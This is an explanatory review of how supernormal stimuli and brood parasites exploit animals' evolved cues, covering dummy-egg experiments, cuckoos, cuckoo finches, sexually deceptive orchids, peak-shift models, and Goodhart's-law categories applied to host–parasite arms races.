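# Supernormal stimuli and brood parasitism as two ways of exploiting evolved proxies

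## Evolved proxies and two ways they are exploited

Animals cannot directly observe what will help them survive and reproduce, so they respond to cues, such as the size of an egg or the scent of a mate, that accompanied good outcomes often enough in the past for selection to favour the response. Such a cue is an evolved proxy, and the animal whose response can be exploited is the receiver. A supernormal stimulus draws a stronger response than the natural stimulus for which the response evolved. A brood parasite leaves its eggs for another species, the host, to raise. Both exploit the receiver's evolved proxy, but they arise in different ways.

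The oystercatcher, a shorebird, will climb onto a plaster egg far larger than its own and try to brood it. Orange Pill Wiki's *The Egg and the Volleyball*, a popular retelling, credits the observation to Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, and compares the dummy to a volleyball in size. Dewey's (2007) psychology textbook reports that Tinbergen's colleague Konrad Lorenz found that a gigantic egg also triggers egg retrieval in the greylag goose.

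A reed warbler, a small brown songbird of European reed beds, sometimes feeds a common cuckoo chick several times its own size. The chick hatches from an egg that a female cuckoo laid in the warbler's nest, and the warbler's own young die. Cuckoo nestlings grow larger than the host's chicks and beg more intensely, and the warbler keeps bringing food.

Both birds spend parental care on something that will never carry their genes. Unlike the plaster egg, which has no ancestors, the cuckoo chick descends from a long line of cuckoos that got past their hosts, while the cuckoos that failed left no descendants. Experiments and measurements are needed to find out how much this difference in history affects the precision of the exploit, but some terms have to be defined first.

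### Why selection works through cues

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes three limits that lead a system with a goal to pursue a proxy for it. First, the goal may be impossible to observe. A warbler at its nest cannot see how many grandchildren it will have, but it can see a gaping beak and hear a begging call. Second, the future may be impossible to predict, and a perfect proxy would require a model that predicts every consequence of every action. Third, an animal that has to choose consistently between options must rank them on a single scale, even when many factors matter.

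The second limit explains why a cue need only work within a certain range. According to John and colleagues, a proxy can reflect only a finite set of environments, which for an organism are the ones its ancestors lived in. Suppose a bird's eggs are 50 to 60 millimetres long, and the larger ones tend to produce stronger chicks. The rules "prefer the larger egg" and "prefer the larger egg, up to 60 millimetres" then lead to the same behaviour in every nest the species has ever had, so selection cannot favour one over the other. The flaw in the first rule matters only when someone gives the bird a plaster egg longer than 60 millimetres.

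Open-ended preferences of this kind do occur. *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* reports an experiment in which a cichlid fish that lives in empty snail shells was offered printed replicas of them. The most exaggerated replicas had attributes three standard deviations above the population mean, and the most common preference curve favoured them. Snails could plausibly grow such shells, so the result does not show a supernormal response. But the preference had no upper limit within the range offered, and the fish can rarely act on it because such shells are scarce in nature. The shells also come from dead snails, so the fish's choices cannot change what later shells look like.

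Cues start to mislead animals when the environment moves outside its old range, or when a cue no longer accompanies what it used to. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, describe animals that humans have "trapped" in this way by suddenly altering their surroundings, so that formerly reliable cues no longer lead to good outcomes. They reserve "ecological trap" for bad choices of habitat and use "evolutionary trap" for any decision that goes wrong for this reason. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) restrict the term "evolutionary trap" to the most severe cases, in which animals prefer the behaviour with the worst result. The stricter sense is more useful here: an evolutionary trap is a changed environment in which an evolved cue leads an animal to prefer a harmful option.

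A stimulus can be both supernormal and a trap, but "supernormal" describes the strength of the response and "trap" describes its consequences. A supernormal dummy egg does little damage if an experimenter removes it after ten minutes. A road surface that insects mistake for water can be a trap even if it attracts them no more strongly than a pond would.

### The cuckoo, the cuckoo finch and the orchids

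In mimicry, the mimic is the organism that imitates and the model is what it imitates. *Mimicry in motion and morphology* defines mimicry as requiring that the receivers themselves have selected the mimic's signals for their similarity to the model's. A cuckoo's egg meets this condition because hosts throw out eggs that look wrong. Resemblance alone does not meet it, so even a well-painted plaster egg does not count as mimicry.

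The common cuckoo (*Cuculus canorus*) never raises its own young. The female removes one or more of the host's eggs when she lays, and her chick, still naked and blind, pushes the remaining eggs and hatchlings out of the nest. According to *Egg Eviction Imposes a Recoverable Cost of Virulence in Chicks*, this habit has fascinated naturalists since Aristotle's time, though the first scientific account of it is only about 220 years old. The species has host-specific races, called gentes, whose eggs resemble their hosts' eggs to varying degrees. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, note that the races facing the strongest rejection by hosts lay the best mimetic eggs.

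Reed warblers inspect what is in the nest. *Continuous Variation Rather than Specialization in the Egg Phenotypes of Cuckoos* describes a population that rejected 61.8% of foreign eggs that researchers had painted plain brown or blue, but only 3.6% of unpainted eggs from other reed warblers' nests (based on just 28 trials). Yet reed warblers will feed a chick that looks nothing like their own.

The cuckoo finch (*Anomalospiza imberbis*) is an African songbird, only distantly related to cuckoos. Its lineage split from its closest relatives, which are also brood parasites, about 20 million years ago. In southern Zambia its most common host is the tawny-flanked prinia, a small grassland warbler. Spottiswoode and Stevens report that cuckoo finch hatchlings usually outcompete all the host's young. Hosts have evolved egg "signatures" in response. Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Categorical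 identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism* that each female's eggs have their own colour and pattern, so no single parasitic egg can match every clutch, and that separate maternal lineages of the parasite specialise on separate host species. Adult female cuckoo finches also mimic other birds. Feeney, Troscianko and colleagues (2015) found in *Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird* that the females' plumage is closer to that of harmless weaver birds than to that of their own nearest relatives.

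When a host benefits from telling its own eggs apart from a parasite's, it is under selection to lay eggs that look less like the parasite's. Selection on a model to become less like its mimic is called chase-away selection. Dixit, Lund and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system* that this is why cuckoo finch eggs remain imperfect copies of host eggs.

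Some orchids exploit mating instead of parental care. Their flowers imitate female insects, and males try to mate with them. In the Mediterranean genus *Ophrys*, the flower imitates the female's scent, appearance and texture. When a male lands on the lip, the enlarged lower petal, and tries to copulate, packets of pollen stick to his body. If he then tries another flower of the same species, the pollen can reach its stigma, the part that receives it. The male gets nothing and, according to *Functional Significance of Labellum Pattern Variation in a Sexually Deceptive Orchid*, usually loses interest in visiting further flowers within a few minutes. Botanists first reported the behaviour more than a century ago, in *Ophrys* and in an Australian genus, and have since confirmed several hundred cases among orchids. *Pollination by sexual deception via pro‐pheromone mimicry* states that, as a general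 rule, only a fraction of the males a flower attracts complete the behaviour that pollination requires.

### Fidelity, specificity and exaggeration

"Precise" could mean several things when applied to an exploit, and much confusion comes from running them together.

Fidelity is how close a mimic comes to its model as the receiver senses both. A human observer may notice differences that the receiver ignores. For example, people can reliably tell prinia eggs from cuckoo finch eggs because fine scribbled lines appear on every prinia egg and on no cuckoo finch egg. *Combined measures of mimetic fidelity explain imperfect mimicry* reports an experiment in which researchers painted scribbles onto cuckoo finch eggs and compared how often prinias rejected the painted and the control eggs. The scribbles made no detectable difference to the rejection rate.

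An exploit is more specific the fewer receiver species it works on. Deceptive orchids vary in specificity. Most imitate the general signals of flowers that offer food, so they attract foraging insects. Those that imitate female insects attract almost exclusively males of one or a few closely related species, because insect mating signals are species-specific, as *Osmophore Structure and Labellum Micromorphology in Ophrys speculum (Orchidaceae)* explains. More than one orchid can still exploit the same insect species. *Sexually deceptive orchids with distinct flower morphologies elicit different behaviours* describes two Australian orchids that attract the same wasp species. The wasps try to mate with the insect-shaped lip of the first orchid and with the glandular tips of the second orchid's sepals, which release the scent.

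Exaggeration is how far a stimulus lies beyond the natural range of the cue. The giant egg is the standard example. It scores poorly on the other two measures, because it is a bad copy of an oystercatcher's egg and a similar dummy also works on a goose. A cuckoo finch egg has the opposite profile. It closely matches some clutches of a particular host and doesn't need to be larger or brighter than the host's own eggs.

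The common cuckoo chick doesn't fully fit either profile. It is larger than the host's young and begs harder, which suggests exaggeration, but its fidelity to a warbler chick is poor. Its specificity is uncertain, since *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports that barn swallows, an uncommon host, did not bring more food when played cuckoo begging calls. The same parasite may therefore rely on fidelity at the egg stage and on something else after hatching.

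### Extremal and adversarial failure

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually quoted as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four effects that go by this name, with public policy, machine learning and AI alignment in mind. They use the term "regulator" for whoever selects on the proxy.

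- In the regressional effect, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise that separates it from the goal, so the options that score highest are on average less good than they look.
- In the extremal effect, selection pushes into a range where the old link between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- In the causal effect, the regulator's own intervention breaks the connection that made the proxy informative.
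- In the adversarial effect, an agent with other goals than the regulator's causes the breakdown.

For an animal, the proxy is the cue, the goal is reproductive success, and the evolved response acts as the regulator. Lamps and giant eggs then look like cases of extremal Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant say can arise in two ways. In the first, the proxy rests on a simplified relationship that was accurate enough over the observed range, as with the bird that prefers larger eggs without limit. In the second, the relationship itself changes past some boundary. Lamps are closer to this, because for nearly all of insects' history the brightest lights at night were in the sky, and now many are on poles. An object can also be a trap when its cue lies within the natural range but has the wrong cause, though the label "extremal" fits such an object less well.

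Cuckoos seem adversarial, and a small model of Manheim and Garrabrant's shows why. The regulator selects on *M*<sub>R</sub> = *G*<sub>R</sub> + *X*, where *G*<sub>R</sub> is its goal and *X* is noise. The agent sees this choice and then selects on *M*<sub>A</sub> = *G*<sub>A</sub> · *X*, its own goal multiplied by the same noise. If *X* averages zero, the agent's metric has no correlation with its goal over all possible states. Once the regulator has kept only the states with high *M*<sub>R</sub>, most of which have high *X*, the correlation becomes positive. In a nest, *X* is whatever makes an egg the host didn't lay look like the host's own. This resemblance is useful to a cuckoo only because the host checks eggs for it.

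Manheim and Garrabrant's wording is hard to apply here because their agent acts "knowing" which metric the regulator will use. A cuckoo probably has no such knowledge, and an orchid has no nervous system and no goals. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to an earlier version of the scheme, points out that the regressional and extremal effects are defined statistically while the adversarial one is defined in terms of agents, which makes it hard to show that the categories exclude one another. In his reply, Manheim concedes that the adversarial category was the least clear. He adds that every failure involving several agents is also one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. So the labels can overlap. If a cuckoo chick succeeds by begging beyond the range of any warbler brood, the exploitation is adversarial in origin and extremal in mechanism.

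John and colleagues offer a way to avoid referring to knowledge. Their agents need not be conscious "or even active in any sense", and random mutation will eventually produce whatever trait raises the proxy most efficiently. Their account does require feedback, meaning that the receiver's response has consequences for the thing it responds to. Orchids meet this requirement because flowers whose scent draws more males set more seed, and the next generation inherits the scent. Lamps do not, since killing more moths doesn't lead to more lamps. "Adversarial" can then mean that selection has shaped the exploit for its effect on the receiver, which is true of plants as well as birds.

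Dummy eggs normally fail the test too. Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends decorated about two hundred fake eggs for his work on gulls, according to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*. Dummy eggs could pass if an experimenter kept the most effective ones from each batch and varied them to make the next, because the experimenter would then be supplying the feedback that cuckoos get from their hosts.

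## What theory predicts about exaggeration and precision

Animals respond more strongly to some unfamiliar stimuli than to any familiar one. Psychologists found this in trained pigeons and rats and called it peak shift, while ethologists found it in inherited responses to eggs and mates and called it supernormal stimulation. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed both bodies of work in *A century of generalization* and saw no difference in principle between the two effects. The patterns they describe hold from insects to mammals, and for both learned and inherited responses. Training experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to evolved responses, with the advantage that the experimenter knows what the animal has experienced.

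### Peak shift and open-ended responses

In a classic 1959 experiment, Hanson rewarded pigeons for responding to light of 550 nanometres but not to light of a slightly different wavelength. The pigeons later responded most strongly to a wavelength on the opposite side of 550 nanometres from the unrewarded light. Ghirlanda and Enquist recount in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* that this peak moved further when the two training lights were closer in wavelength.

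The traditional explanation, which goes back to Kenneth Spence in 1937, subtracts one curve from another. Suppose a bird's own eggs have size 10 in some unit, and objects of size 8, such as pebbles, are not worth brooding. The response to real eggs spreads to similar sizes as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve centred on 10. Inhibition spreads from 8 in the same way but is half as strong. If both curves have a standard deviation of 2, the net response to an object of size *x* is

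*R*(*x*) = exp(−(*x* − 10)²/8) − ½ exp(−(*x* − 8)²/8).

At size 10, the response is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. For a slightly larger egg, excitation falls a little but inhibition falls more, so the response rises to 0.74 near size 10.6. It then drops to 0.54 at size 12, 0.13 at size 14 and almost zero at size 20. If the pebbles have size 6 instead of 8, the peak moves back to about 10.2, which agrees with Hanson's finding about distance.

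So peak shift is small. Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj (2005), in *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution*, call it a "directional, but limited" preference. Bumblebees in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* (2023) visited a new stimulus, one step further from the unrewarded one, about as often as the stimulus that had brought them food. Peak shift also requires the unrewarded stimuli to lie on only one side of the rewarded one. If we add useless objects of size 12 that inhibit as strongly as those of size 8, the peak returns to exactly 10. *When time matters* (2026), a conditioning study, gives this cancellation as its reason for expecting no peak shift when unrewarded stimuli flank the rewarded one.

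A bird that prefers an egg twice the normal size must be using some other rule, such as "bigger is better", or *R*(*x*) = *x*. This rule has no peak, so the response grows with egg size until the bird's senses or body reach their limits.

Ghirlanda and Enquist propose an explanation for why some responses have a peak and others don't. They describe a stimulus by how strongly it activates each receptor cell in a sense organ. To measure how much two stimuli overlap, they multiply the activations cell by cell and add the products. If an eye has just two cells and a familiar egg activates them at 0.6 and 0.2, the egg's overlap with itself is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. A brighter egg that activates them at 0.9 and 0.3 has an overlap with the familiar egg of 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.60. By this measure, the brighter egg fits the memory of the familiar egg better than the familiar egg does.

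The predicted response depends on a stimulus's overlap with the rewarded stimulus minus its overlap with the unrewarded one. This difference keeps growing along a straight line from the unrewarded stimulus through the rewarded one and beyond. Increases in brightness or loudness follow such a line because they make every affected cell more active. Changes in wavelength excite some cells more and others less, so they don't follow such a line, and the model predicts a peak. Ghirlanda and Enquist found the same division in their review of the data. When a change rearranges a constant amount of stimulation, the response peaks close to the familiar stimulus and rises little above its level there. When a change adds stimulation, the response often keeps rising, and some new stimuli produce a considerably stronger response than the familiar one. Size probably works like brightness and loudness, since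 a larger egg covers more of the retina.

An open-ended response can also favour weaker stimuli. In one experiment that Ghirlanda and Enquist use, some rats learned to respond to noise at 87 decibels and not at 78, while others learned the opposite. In both groups the response rose from the unrewarded level towards the rewarded one, so the second group responded more as the noise became quieter. The direction of exaggeration therefore depends on what the animal has learned to ignore. One known failure of the overlap measure is that it cannot explain how animals generalise between tilted lines, which all activate the same small patch of cells near their centre.

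### Responses that selection never tested

Staddon (1975) applied similar reasoning to evolution in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*. Responses to stimuli that never occurred were not selected against, as with the bird whose eggs never exceeded 60 millimetres. Brooding pebbles and stunted eggs was selected against, so the response shifted away from small objects, with no opposing selection against responding to unusually large ones.

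This explains why a response to giant eggs can persist, but not why it should be strong, since an untested response could just as well be weak. Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002) show in *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution* why weak responses don't protect a receiver for long once something is evolving to exploit it.

The "Game of Presence" has two players. An actor is either present or absent, and a reactor decides how much effort *x* to spend on it. When the actor is present, it gains *x* and the reactor gains *x* − *x*². The reactor does best at *x* = 0.5, where it gains 0.25, but the actor always gains more from greater effort. If the reactor knows whether the actor is present, effort evolves to 0.5 and stays there.

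In the more realistic version, the reactor must recognise the actor by its appearance. Actors can mutate from one appearance to another, and reactors carry a separate inherited response to each. Enquist and colleagues simulated populations of 100 actors and 100 reactors for 15,000 generations, starting from the equilibrium. The equilibrium held only when one appearance was possible. With two or more, actors kept switching to new appearances that drew an effort above 0.5 from reactors, and the average effort rose with the number of appearances available. Appearances spread widely even when producing them took 0.1 off the actor's payoff.

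The cause is drift. As long as no actor uses an appearance, a reactor's response to it doesn't affect reproduction, so mutations can shift that response to any level. Suppose ten unused appearances each draw a random effort between 0 and 1. The chance that none draws more than 0.5 is 1 in 1,024, and the highest effort will be about 0.9 on average. An actor that happens to adopt the appearance drawing 0.9 gains that amount and leaves the reactor with 0.09. Selection then weakens the response to that appearance, but the responses to the unused ones keep drifting.

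Reactors could escape exploitation only if they had a correct response stored for everything they might ever see. Enquist and colleagues point out that a sense organ with 1,000 on-off receptors can register 2<sup>1000</sup> patterns, more than any brain or genome could list. Animals therefore have to generalise, which produces the biases that pigeons and rats show. The same argument covers dummy eggs, whose appearance no actor had ever used. According to Enquist and colleagues, the continuing race also requires a large and growing set of strategies, decisions that respond to what the other player does, and a conflict of interest.

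The changes in the simulation have no direction, because its appearances are only numbered and none is larger or brighter than another. Enquist and Arak had earlier tried to predict a direction using artificial neural networks, programs of simple connected units loosely modelled on nerve cells. In their 1994 model, a network with a seven-by-seven retina evolved to tell a coloured pattern from other patterns, while the pattern evolved to be recognised. The patterns became brighter and strikingly symmetrical. Enquist and Arak concluded that any visual system that must recognise objects from different angles will have a hidden preference for symmetry.

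Bullock and Cliff, in *The Role of 'Hidden Preferences' in the Artificial Co-evolution of Symmetrical Signals*, repeated Enquist and Arak's simulation and got the same result. They then changed one setting, rotating the patterns in steps of 22.5 degrees instead of 90. With the original 90-degree steps, a pattern with four matching quarters looked the same every time. With the smaller steps, the patterns evolved towards a single bold colour, and patterns that started out symmetrical lost their structure. The preference for bright colours remained, but the other bias was towards uniformity, and the complex symmetry came from the rotations the modellers had chosen.

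In *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?* (1995), Marian Dawkins and Tim Guilford argued more broadly that very small networks may not behave like real recognition systems in the ways that matter, and that their responses to exaggerated signals may not closely parallel peak shift or supernormal responses. Their criticism weakens the case for using such networks to predict which exaggerations animals will prefer. It doesn't affect the drift argument, which doesn't depend on any network.

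### When rejecting a parasite pays

Brood parasites may face limits on exaggeration even when their hosts have exploitable biases, because a host that accepts a parasite loses heavily and hosts can evolve to reject them.

Suppose a host saves 4 units of reproductive success by rejecting a parasite and loses 1 by rejecting one of its own young. If *p* is the probability that a given individual in the nest is a parasite, rejecting it increases the host's expected reproductive success when 4*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 20%. If only 2% of nests contain a parasite, a host with no other information should not reject any of the young in its nest.

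The host can also use the suspect's appearance. The likelihood ratio of an appearance is how many times more often it occurs among parasites than among the host's own young. Multiplying the odds before looking by this ratio gives the odds after looking. Rejection breaks even at odds of 1 to 4. At 2% parasitism the starting odds are 2 to 98, so the ratio has to exceed about 12 to favor rejection. At 10% parasitism it has to exceed 2.25, and at 20% it only has to exceed 1. A host with unchanged eyesight should therefore become much readier to reject as parasites become more common.

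Reed warblers seem to do this. *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* reports experiments on two populations, one that often rejected model eggs and one that seldom did. The two were about equally able to recognise the eggs but responded differently. Rejection became more common where cuckoos posed a greater threat.

The same arithmetic limits exaggeration. Suppose host chicks beg with an average intensity of 10 and parasite chicks with an average of 14, both with a standard deviation of 2. A chick that begs at intensity *s* then has a likelihood ratio of exp(*s* − 12). At 2% parasitism, the host should reject chicks above 14.5, which means accepting 60% of the parasites and rejecting about 1% of its own young. At 20%, the cut-off falls to 12, and the host accepts only 16% of the parasites. If parasites instead averaged 11, the cut-off at 2% parasitism would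 be 20.5, and they would be almost safe because hardly any chick of either species begs that hard. At 20% parasitism, the host would still accept 40% of them.

*Parasites and supernormal manipulation* (Holen, Sætre and colleagues, 2001) models how supernormal signals evolve between parasites and hosts. In the model, parasites choose how intensely to signal and hosts choose whether to accept. A stronger signal can bring a parasite more care, up to an intensity that is optimal for the parasite. The only possible stable outcome is that hosts accept every signal and parasites signal at this optimum. It is stable only if the optimum lies below a threshold that depends on how common parasitism is. If the optimum lies above the threshold, hosts that reject strong signals can invade, because the exaggeration itself reveals the parasite. Supernormal manipulation should therefore last only where parasitism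 is rare enough. Holen and colleagues discuss the common cuckoo chick and *Ophrys* orchids as possible cases.

Rarity also slows the evolution of defences, which biologists call the rare-enemy effect. At 2% parasitism, a mutation that helps a host spot parasites is useful in one nest out of fifty, whereas a mutation that makes a parasite more convincing is tested in every nest the parasite enters. Selection for deception can therefore be much stronger than selection for detection, even though a parasitised host may lose its whole brood.

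Defence at one stage makes parasites rarer at the next, so hosts need stronger evidence to reject them there. If 2% of nests had a parasitic egg and hosts throw out 60% of those eggs, fewer than 1% of broods will contain a parasitic chick, and the likelihood ratio needed to reject a chick rises from 12 to about 31. The risk of mistakes about individual chicks is not enough to explain why reed warblers inspect eggs but feed any chick. A cuckoo chick several times the size of a warbler provides evidence far stronger than a ratio of 31, since no warbler chick ever looks like it.

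In *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts*, Lotem (1993) identified a different risk, that a host could learn to recognize the wrong chick. A host would have to learn what its own chicks look like, most simply from its first brood. If that brood contains a cuckoo, the cuckoo is the only chick left to learn from, and the host would then reject its own young for the rest of its life. The risk is lower with eggs because a host usually sees its own eggs next to the foreign one.

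Many hosts accept even eggs that look nothing like their own. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* gives two possible explanations. One is equilibrium, in which rejecting eggs would do hosts more harm than good at current rates of parasitism. The other is evolutionary lag, in which hosts would benefit from rejecting eggs but haven't yet evolved the ability. In support of lag, it cites calculations that many hosts would benefit from rejection, and the fact that old hosts of cowbirds (American brood parasites) reject more strongly than new ones. At equilibrium, parasites can go on succeeding with poor copies of host eggs, but under lag they can do so only until hosts evolve defences.

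### Why copies stay imperfect

Once hosts start rejecting parasites, closer copies survive better, but parasites often don't evolve perfect ones. Most research on why comes from Batesian mimicry, in which a harmless species resembles a noxious one and predators avoid both. Hoverflies that look like wasps and bees are the standard example, and many are poor likenesses. Gilbert (2005) weighs the main explanations in *The Evolution of Imperfect Mimicry*.

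One explanation for hoverflies' imperfect mimicry of wasps is that accurate colours take a lot of resources to produce. Another relies on kin selection, which favours traits that help relatives. If better mimicry makes predators more willing to test anything with wasp colours, a hoverfly with more accurate colours puts its nearby relatives at greater risk. A third, due to Sherratt, is that a mimic living among several models does best with an appearance between theirs, because resembling each one gives it some protection. Gilbert concludes that only this multiple-model theory fits all the facts about hoverflies.

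Selection for accuracy can also stop. Gilbert describes an experiment by Lindström and colleagues in which birds hunted mealworms, some of which the researchers had made into models with one of two levels of distastefulness. When the model tasted very bad, the birds did not discriminate, and poor mimics did well. When it was common and only slightly distasteful, the birds told model and mimic apart. Mistaking a foul-tasting mealworm for a good one harms a bird, much as throwing out its own egg harms a host. In both cases, the more harmful the error, the more difference the bird will tolerate between model and mimic. Selection for accuracy also nearly stops for the modest parasite in the begging example, which at 2% parasitism would gain almost nothing by reducing its average from 11 to 10.

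Human observers may also overestimate how much a mismatch matters to the host. Prinias ignored the scribbles that distinguish their eggs from those of cuckoo finches, so there was no selection for scribbles on the parasite's eggs.

Chase-away selection offers a different explanation, in which the parasite's eggs remain imperfect copies because the host's eggs keep changing. Suppose that in each generation the parasite's eggs close a fifth of the colour gap, and the host's eggs then move 0.1 units further away. The gap settles at 0.5 units, because a fifth of 0.5 is the 0.1 units that the host regains. Stronger selection on the parasite narrows the gap but cannot close it while the host's eggs keep moving away.

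Gilbert doubts that evolutionary chases between model and mimic matter in Batesian mimicry. Models suffer when mimics teach predators that wasp-coloured prey is safe to eat, and they evolve away from the mimics' appearance. But he argues that selection is always stronger on the mimic, which always catches up, and he sees no evidence that colour patterns are constantly changing.

His reasons apply only partly to birds' eggs. A wasp with unusual colours is at a disadvantage because predators don't recognise it as a wasp, so selection keeps wasps alike. But a host that lays unusual eggs gains if she knows her own eggs, because few parasites can match them. Selection therefore favours variety among hosts. The host is also both model and receiver, so she benefits directly when her eggs become easier to tell apart. The rare-enemy effect still works against her, which suggests that the chase should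 be fastest where parasitism is common and hosts reject often. A 50-year record of cuckoo finch and host eggs makes it possible to look for this chase directly.

Explanations for imperfect mimicry predict different mismatches. If mismatches persist because receivers overlook them, they should occur mainly in traits that don't affect rejection. If they persist because selection for better mimicry has become too weak, copies should be worse where parasites are rarer. A parasite with several models should look intermediate between them, while one that lags behind an evolving model should resemble the model's earlier appearance. Orchid scents can differ from those of the females they imitate, and this difference may also make the orchids more attractive.

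### Does selection on a proxy always make it worse?

John and colleagues argue that whenever selection or incentives act on an imperfect proxy for a goal, the proxy comes under pressure to track that goal less closely. Their proposed rule would cover eggs, exam scores and company targets. They add that the proxy often fails only partially.

The rule plainly holds for cuckoos. Hosts accept eggs that look like their own, which rewards cuckoos for laying such eggs, and an egg's appearance then becomes a less reliable sign of who laid it. But the rule describes one pressure, and others may be stronger. In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (2024), a commentary on the article, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues argue that a diverse and changing pool of agents mitigates proxy failure.

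The prinia supports their side. Parasitism favoured hosts whose eggs carried individual signatures, so an egg's appearance became better evidence of ownership than it would be in a species whose females all lay the same plain egg. Throughout this process, cuckoo finches were evolving closer copies, which is the pressure that John and colleagues describe. John and colleagues' rule predicts that the proxy will be attacked, but it cannot predict whether the host or the parasite will be ahead at a given time. To do that, it would have to include how fast each can change and in how many ways.

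In *The evolution of manipulative cheating*, Liu, West and colleagues (2022) model a group whose members can spend effort on their own reproduction, on manipulating others into helping them, or on suppressing manipulation. With one way to manipulate and one way to block it, all three settle at stable levels, and some manipulation persists. With two ways to manipulate, each needing its own countermeasure, the levels can rise and fall in cycles. Enquist and colleagues found much the same in a very different model, which was stable only as long as there was one possible appearance. Liu and colleagues modelled individuals of one species that may be related, so their numbers don't apply to hosts and parasites. Still, eggs vary in ground colour and in several features of their markings, so a stable outcome seems less likely for them than for a trait that can only become larger or smaller.

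### Predictions for fidelity, specificity and exaggeration

These theories make different predictions depending on whether anything selects the exploiting stimulus for its effect and whether the receiver rejects bad copies.

| | No exploiter under selection | Exploiter under selection, receivers reject poor copies | Exploiter under selection, receivers accept nearly everything |
|---|---|---|---|
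| **Fidelity** | Only as good as chance makes it | High in the traits receivers check, and higher where exploitation is common | Low, except in the cues that trigger the response |
| **Specificity** | As narrow or broad as the cue itself | High, because matching one receiver's model means missing another's | Depends on how widely receivers share the cue |
| **Exaggeration** | Can be extreme, especially in size or intensity | Small in the traits receivers check | Can be large, up to the exploiter's own costs and the threshold for rejection |

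When no exploiter is under selection, any match between stimulus and cue is accidental. A dummy or a lamp can be far outside the natural range, and on an intensity dimension it may become more effective the more extreme it is. On dimensions such as colour, where a change shifts stimulation from some receptors to others, the most effective dummy should be only slightly beyond the natural stimulus. An accidental stimulus can still be specific if the cue it matches belongs to a single species, as many mating signals do. High specificity alone is therefore weak evidence that selection shaped an exploit. A close match in several independent traits is much better evidence, because all of them are unlikely to match by chance.

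When the exploiter is under selection, whether it evolves exaggeration or precision depends largely on the receiver. The same cuckoo should lay closely matching eggs for a host that inspects eggs, but can have a chick with exaggerated signals if that host never inspects chicks. Evidence that a common parasite kept exaggerating a signal its hosts could use for rejection would count against Holen's model. Chase-away selection would be in doubt if host eggs kept the same colours for many generations under heavy parasitism, in a population that often rejects eggs and could still evolve new egg colours.

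## Experiments with dummy eggs and other artificial models

Ethologists tested how far a response can extend beyond the natural range of stimuli by making extreme models from plaster, wood and paper and recording how animals reacted.

### Oystercatchers and giant eggs

In *The Study of Instinct* (1951), Tinbergen described offering oystercatchers a choice of three eggs: one of normal oystercatcher size, one the size of a herring gull's egg, and one twice as long as a herring gull's egg. The birds usually chose the largest. Tinbergen also reported that they preferred a clutch of five eggs to their usual three.

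Tinbergen's early tests on herring gulls, published with H. L. Booy in 1937, suggested that an egg's colour hardly mattered. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948), he recalled that shape was important, while blue, yellow, black and white eggs all worked equally well. Red was the exception, because herring gulls throw red objects out of their nests, for reasons nobody had explained. A gull that found a bright red wooden egg of normal size and shape kept starting to sit down, because the shape triggered brooding, and then pecking at the egg instead, because the colour triggered attack. If the gull did manage to sit, it settled, because it then responded to the feel of the egg rather than its colour.

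### Herring gulls choosing between dummies

Gerard Baerends, Rudolf Drent and their group at Groningen offered herring gulls pairs of dummy eggs over twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974, according to Ruwet (1999) in *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*. Most of the tests used egg retrieval, in which a gull rolls a stray egg back into the nest with its bill. The experimenters put two dummies on the rim of the nest and noted which one the gull rolled in first.

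A gull often favours one side of the nest whatever lies there, so choosing a dummy on the other side is stronger evidence that it prefers that dummy. The group therefore chose each new pair of dummies, and their arrangement, based on what the bird had just done. They called this "playing chess with the gulls". Delius (1984), reviewing the group's monograph, *The Herring Gull and its Egg*, found their case for the method convincing. But he thought its rules were too unclear for anyone else to repeat it easily, and some of the test protocols were rather arbitrary.

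The dummies ranged from half to twice the length of a normal egg. Gulls were more likely to retrieve larger dummies, but they also showed a weaker preference for the normal size. After watching the birds, Baerends and Drent attributed this second preference to fear of the larger dummies. A dummy of twice the normal length has eight times the volume, so some fear is unsurprising. Exaggerating a cue can therefore set off a second response that works against the first.

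Gulls responded slightly less strongly to dummies that were too broad or too long for their size than to normally proportioned ones. They responded even less strongly to cylinders and prisms, but still rolled them in and incubated them. They preferred small, dark, numerous speckles on a light background.

Herring gulls preferred background colours in the order green, brown, yellow, blue and red. They therefore preferred green to brown, which is close to the usual background of their own eggs. A peak shift away from red might explain this, but yellow, which lies between green and brown in hue, ranked below both. The comparison is also hard to interpret because, as Delius complained, Baerends and Drent did not relate their paints to the colour scales they had used for real eggs. Paints differ in brightness as well as hue, and Delius and Thompson showed in *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences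 in Herring Gull Chicks* that the chicks' colour preferences depend on brightness.

The group then combined several of the preferred features in one dummy. It was 50% larger than a real egg, with normal proportions, a green background and dense dark speckles, and the gulls clearly preferred it to real eggs. The standard dummies, painted to imitate real eggs, had been less effective than the originals, and Delius thought the reason had not been adequately explained. Real eggs apparently had some attraction that the standard dummies lacked. If the green dummy lacked it too, its exaggerated features more than compensated.

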